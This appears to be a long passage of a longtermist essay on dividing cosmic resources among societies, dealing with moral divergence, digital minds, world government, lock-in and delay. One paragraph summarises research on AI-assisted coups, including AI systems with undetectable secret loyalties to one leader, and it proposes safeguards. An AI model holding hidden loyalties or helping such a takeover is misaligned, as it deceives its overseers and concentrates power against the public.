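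People who have never met can also end up alike because the same process selected them. If anyone could claim star systems by arriving first, the resources might go to a few people who were unusually willing and able to grab them. Over longer periods, people who save for the distant future tend to grow richer than people who spend now, so patient people might eventually own most of the cosmos. Forethought points out that people can be extremely patient in pursuit of a misguided ideal, though patience may be a virtue.

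### What drives them apart

The main counterargument is that people have hardly begun to reflect on morality. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres must still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction can leave them very far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that moral reflection is at least partly a random walk, and that present agreement is weak evidence of where people will end up. If the steps were purely random and independent, the typical distance between two walkers would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would put them about ten times as far apart.

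Technology could make the walks longer and more varied. Some people might remain human while others became digital and redesigned their own minds. They might consult AI advisers with different training and personalities. They would also have to choose how to trade one good against another, how much to trust intuition over simple theories, and how far to let reflection move them from their original beliefs. Each choice could separate them further.

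Societies' views can diverge, however, without their errors becoming independent. Two societies could reflect for a million years and end up disagreeing about beauty, justice and pleasure, without either asking whether anyone can wrong a piece of software. Forethought notes that some people may accept only reflection that protects a favourite belief, much as politicians choose advisers who share their worldview. One such belief is an overwhelming concern for the interests of biological humans. If every society protected that belief, further reflection would not correct the mistake about digital minds.

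The essay *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* gives another reason to expect lasting differences. It defines a moral endpoint as a position that cannot be improved by its own standards. Its example contrasts Confucians, who think people are bad by nature and need rites to improve them, with a simplified kind of Taoist, who thinks people are good by nature and the rites make them worse. Both positions are coherent, and if a superintelligent Confucian and a superintelligent Taoist would each examine the world and decide not to change, there are at least two endpoints. According to the essay, it is also likely that some people would consistently prefer an empty universe because it contains no suffering, while others would consistently prefer one full of flourishing life.

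Facts rule out some positions, because people tend to abandon policies they see failing. The author also expects advanced AI to make moral views more uniform, and accepts that all the serious competitors for power might be heading for the same endpoint. American and Chinese societies might reach one endpoint, for example, while a Nazi society would have reached another. The author guesses that humanity is close to the dividing lines between endpoints, in which case modest differences at the time of settlement could matter a great deal. But having several endpoints helps the hedge only if the societies that receive shares are heading for different ones.

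Shared AI advisers might make the societies' moral views converge again. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) put 500 moral questions to models from three leading companies and to human annotators. Two models gave the same verdict 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for two people. The models' reasons were much more alike than people's were. On everyday moral cases, the overlap between the principles that two models chose averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for two people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' preferences become more similar as the models grow, and suggested that their training data might be a cause. However, *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found little agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. *Inducing language models to assert their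 own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), which bears more directly on digital minds, found that safety training made three small models attribute less of a mind to themselves, to chatbots and to animals. The models rated animals' minds at 4.0 out of 10 on average, while people rated them at 6.3. If every society's advisers had similar training, they might all underrate the minds of the same beings.

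### Variety of the kind the hedge needs

The number of value systems in a division is a poor measure of its variety. Compared with a single society, three independent societies reduce the variance to a third, while a million societies with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduce it only to a half. The value systems must also differ on the questions where a mistake would be grave. For example, a hundred religions that all teach that only humans have souls may give the same answer about digital minds.

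*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports that in surveys of 3,500 Americans between 2021 and 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported a ban on developing it. Dividing cosmic resources in a way that represented the public could therefore produce some societies that gave digital minds rights, some that refused, and some that never created them. The last group would avoid both mistreating digital minds and losing control to them, but would give up a great deal if digital lives could be very good. Dividing the resources among the owners of AI companies might produce far fewer societies that opposed owning digital minds.

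One dissenting society can also do more good than its share of resources suggests. Forethought points out that a minority who care about digital beings can pay the others to treat them better, if improving those beings' lives is cheap. If all the societies make the same mistake and overlook digital beings, none will offer to pay.

Observers can look for shared causes of moral mistakes, even though they can't measure the correlation between mistakes that nobody has yet recognised. Societies are more likely to err independently if they have different histories, consult differently trained advisers and don't all profit from the same practice. Agreement among such societies is better evidence that they are right than agreement among a hundred societies that learned their values from the same source.

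Keeping societies apart would preserve their independence, but it would also stop them from correcting one another. Williams argues that a society needs a marketplace of ideas in which correct ideas eventually spread. He imagines a philosopher who knows that people should protect conscious beings, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who can design a net that doesn't harm them. The dolphins don't benefit until the three combine what they know and the result reaches the fishermen. Societies can keep some independence and still correct one another to some extent if they form their views separately and then exchange arguments without pressuring one another to agree.

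Societies must also be able to act on what they learn, especially about mistakes they all share. Williams recommends saving resources for moral emergencies and writing laws that expire unless people renew them. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing a civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery. A society that locked in its treatment of digital minds when it first settled space would take the same kind of risk.

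Trying to exclude dangerous value systems from a division of cosmic resources can make the remaining ones more alike. Someone who admits only the views she finds decent will tend to admit those that share her assumptions. If she believes that nobody can wrong a piece of software, she may consider a group dangerous because it would sacrifice human comfort for digital minds. Banning specific acts instead of excluding whole groups would preserve more variety.

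## A world government that polices the shares

Dividing the cosmos seems to require a single institution to stop destroyers, enforce bargains and collect taxes for the moral public goods that independent owners would neglect. A world government could do all of this, but its mistakes would affect every share, so even societies with different histories and advisers could fail together.

### A safer future that is worth less

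*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi for Forethought, includes a case called Strong World Government, in which advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments unite under a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero. But this government reduces cultural and moral diversity and locks in more authoritarian control, which makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

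Suppose a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% less valuable. If surviving without the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. The government is therefore the worse choice, but choosing by Maxipok would still favour it because it makes existential catastrophe less likely. The government is worth having only if the extinction risk it removes is larger than the fraction of the future's value it gives up.

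The comparison changes if the danger keeps returning. With a 1% risk in every century, humanity has a 95.1% chance of surviving five centuries and a 94.1% chance of surviving six. Assuming nearly all the value lies in the far future, a government that ended the risk for good would therefore be worth the 5% loss if the danger would otherwise have lasted six centuries or more.

Other civilisations might also replace humanity if it died out, which weakens the case for a world government. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50% if humans died out but most other mammals survived, as they might after an engineered pandemic. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if nobody on Earth did. If these replacements did as well as humans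 on average, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less. A government that reduced the future's value by 5% would then have to remove an extinction risk of more than 20% to be worthwhile.

The 5% is an assumption. One reader of the article replied that most arrangements that could become permanent and lead away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value humanity could otherwise achieve. If so, a permanent authoritarian government might count as an existential catastrophe, and Maxipok would oppose it. The reader also objected that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so one counterexample doesn't refute it, and critics would have to show that people who followed some other rule would usually do better.

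For the observer with 60% credence in view A, the loss from reduced diversity depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose the government gave the whole cosmos to A's adherents. If value grows linearly, she would lose nothing, since she would have chosen that anyway. If value grows with the square root of resources, her expected score would fall from 0.72 to 0.60, a loss of about 17%, and the government would have to remove an equally large extinction risk to make up for it.

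### One authority over every share

In the earlier model, with a million powerholders and a destroyer rate of one in a million, a government that stopped every destroyer would raise the expected value from 0.18 to 0.50. Suppose the government also had a chance f of failing so badly that every share became worthless. Adding more shares wouldn't reduce f. The expected value would then be 0.50 × (1 − f), which is above 0.18 as long as f is below about 63%. But commitments that stopped 99% of destroyers would also bring the expected value close to 0.50, so the government would do better than the commitments only if f were below about 1%.

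The chance of failure also grows with time. A government with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling to a permanent tyranny each century would have a 63% chance of doing so within 100,000 years.

A small group might capture the government. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) draws on Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's analysis of how people could use advanced AI in coups. AI systems could be loyal to one leader rather than to an institution, or have secret loyalties that nobody could detect. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Possible safeguards include training AI to refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers and having several branches of government oversee it. These safeguards would matter more under a world government, because no foreign power could resist it or shelter its opponents.

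A group that captured the world government could extend its rule in stages, without a plan for ruling forever. It could use ten years in power to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which Forethought calls lock-in escape velocity. If its leaders could design the preferences of new generations, they would not need to suppress dissent. MacAskill expects people who become dictators to be unusually prone to sadism, narcissism and psychopathy.

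A majority could do great damage without a coup. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people could ban things they don't especially value but a minority values highly. Suppose ten equally likely linear views get equal shares, which guarantees 0.1 of the future's possible value. Suppose also that 90% of what each view could achieve depends on one good that the other nine don't care about. If the majority bans one of these goods, the expected value falls by 9%. If it bans all ten, every view still has its share, but the future achieves only 0.01 of its possible value.

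A constitution could forbid such bans, but its drafters might get other rules wrong. Most democracies elect their leaders by plurality vote, in which each voter names one candidate. Forethought notes that decades of research have produced much better methods, and that almost no major institution has adopted them, because changing the method changes who holds power. A world government that began with a poor voting method might keep it for the same reason.

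Rules about space could also come too early. The Outer Space Treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system hold vastly more resources than the Moon. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues more generally that treaties passed now could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later help people write better ones. This objection is strongest against treaties that assign resources permanently. A treaty that only required countries to agree before anyone claimed a star would leave most decisions for later.

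### Policing with less government

Powerholders could bind themselves to specific rules before anyone leaves the solar system. For example, two countries could agree to align all their military and law-enforcement AI with a treaty. Forethought thinks the countries could verify this alignment if they learned to read an AI system's goals from its neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can do this reliably today. Such a treaty would give no one the power to decide new questions for everyone, so a captured government or a hostile majority could do less harm.

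Contracts between individual groups would limit the damage further. If common-sense people and utilitarians agreed on a faulty contract about the Milky Way, they would suffer most of the harm, and other groups could write better ones. This advantage would shrink if every contract relied on the same AI model to enforce it, because one flaw in the model could affect them all. Contracts also can't restrain people who never sign them, and destroyers have good reason not to sign.

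If defence is much easier than attack, groups could keep their shares without a common enforcer. Castles and trenches gave defenders such an advantage on Earth, but attackers eventually overcame them. Forethought suggests that the advantage might be permanent in space once technology stops advancing. A permanent advantage would protect even a very unequal division. The most powerful groups at the time would hold nearly everything if anyone could keep what they reached first, and the richest would if governments auctioned the stars. The advantage would also protect owners who filled their galaxies with suffering.

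A world government with narrow powers might be most useful for a short period before settlement, when people had to agree on shares and test one another's commitments. Afterwards, defence and contracts could do more to protect the shares. But a government that controlled all the launch sites would be well placed to extend its own mandate.

### How long a division could last

An AI system could uphold a constitution for a very long time by backing itself up and checking its goals against the original. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The system would also need the power to enforce the constitution. In an argument MacAskill takes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the founders would give it control of the police and armed forces, or make the AI that runs them obey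 it.

Copying errors would not be much of an obstacle. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-100-billion chance of flipping on any given day. A single copy of a bit then has a less than 3% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. If the system instead keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value each day, an error survives only if at least three copies flip on the same day. For a petabyte of data (8 × 10^15 bits), the chance of even one such error in a billion years is about three in 100,000.

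Errors of reasoning are harder to prevent. An enforcer whose goal is to create as much happiness as possible might accept a clever but mistaken argument that a new kind of mind is twice as happy as existing ones, and fill its galaxies with minds that feel nothing. Its stored goals wouldn't have changed. If every copy reasons the same way, consulting the original won't reveal the mistake. The founders could forbid the system to consider such arguments, but then it couldn't correct any moral errors they had made.

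Distance is another difficulty. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argued that no single culture could last across many star systems, because signals can't travel faster than light and the settlements would drift apart culturally. If each settlement had its own enforcers, they could work without regular contact, but they couldn't compare what they had learned. Drift would matter less to a division of resources than to a world culture, because the groups might keep their borders while their values changed. The cosmos would then still contain many value systems, though perhaps not the ones that the original shares were meant to represent.

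Even people who take lock-in seriously have called the case for it incomplete. *Weak point in most important century* calls its writer's earlier account "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supported it. MacAskill is not certain either. He estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover, which would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

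### Waiting before dividing

Powerholders who don't know which value system is right could also postpone the division and try to find out. Forethought discusses several ways to postpone it. Countries could ban claims to resources outside the solar system, or require international approval for them. These rules could take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also allow only scientific missions to leave the solar system. Forethought says it has no good answers to questions such as whether to divide space equally among living people, what to reserve for future generations and whether owners may create beings who suffer.

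Learning first is better than acting now if the knowledge gained is worth more than the value lost by waiting. Suppose the observer could reflect until her confidence in either view rose above 60%. If she decides today, she can expect 0.60 with linear value and 0.72 with square-root value. The table shows the largest fraction of the future's value she should give up to reflect first. In the square-root column, she still divides resources afterwards, according to her new credences.

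| Confidence after reflection | Largest worthwhile cost, linear value | Largest worthwhile cost, square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 14% | 5% |
| 80% | 25% | 13% |
| 90% | 33% | 20% |
| 100% | 40% | 28% |

Delay is worth less with square-root value because splitting already protects her from much of the possible loss.

Even if a thousand of the 20 billion reachable galaxies moved out of reach every year, waiting a thousand years to settle space would lose only one in 20,000 of them. The risk of extinction could matter far more. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction each century that settling space would have removed, the same wait would lose almost 10% of the expected value. To make up for that, reflection would have to raise her confidence to about 66% with linear value, or 76% with square-root value. A 5,000-year wait would lose about 39%, so even perfect knowledge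 would barely make up for it with linear value and would not with square-root value.

The knowledge is also useless unless powerholders act on it. If reflection always found the right view but they followed it only half the time, and otherwise produced nothing of value, the expected value would be 0.50. With linear value, the observer would do better to split the resources 60/40 immediately. One reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* was more hopeful about people who want to do whatever is right than about people committed to a particular cause, because the former should reach similar conclusions as they share what they know. Someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows have no such reason to converge.

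Delaying space settlement would need policing too. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach, so one group that broke the ban could claim almost everything. A country that seized resources inside the solar system might outgrow all the others without fighting, since the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Forethought thinks the world will probably not choose to wait.

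Temporary agreements may be easier to reach than permanent ones. According to another reply to the article, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on anything that fixed particular values. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Negotiations on definitive agreements began five years later, and these took effect four years after that. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living.

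A reauthorisation clause, under which a law lapses unless people renew it, can correct a mistake only while the mistake is reversible. It can end a ban on settlement, but it can't bring back settlers who have already left or move them out of systems they can defend. The clause also gives the people who most want to leave a reason to block renewal of the ban. Keeping the ban in place until the parties agreed on a division would remove that incentive, but anyone who preferred the ban could then refuse every proposal.

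Powerholders could also divide part of the cosmos now and reserve the rest. One reader of the article proposed that a deliberate, comprehensive process of reflection should govern at least some fraction of future resources. He thought this fraction could come close to its best possible use, and that without such a process humanity was unlikely to get far above zero, because a few overlooked considerations could ruin almost everything. Suppose unreflective owners achieve 5% of the possible value of their shares, while reserved resources have a 50% chance of achieving all of theirs and otherwise achieve nothing. Reserving a tenth of the cosmos would then raise the expected value of the whole from 5% to 9.5% of what is possible. Each further percentage point reserved would add 0.45 percentage points, so a risk-neutral observer would want the largest reserve the other powerholders would accept.

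The reserve would need guardians who could keep settlers out for centuries without taking its galaxies for themselves. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever guarded the reserve could also seize and hold it. Several groups could guard it together and watch one another, which would lower the risk of theft unless they all agreed to divide the reserve among themselves.
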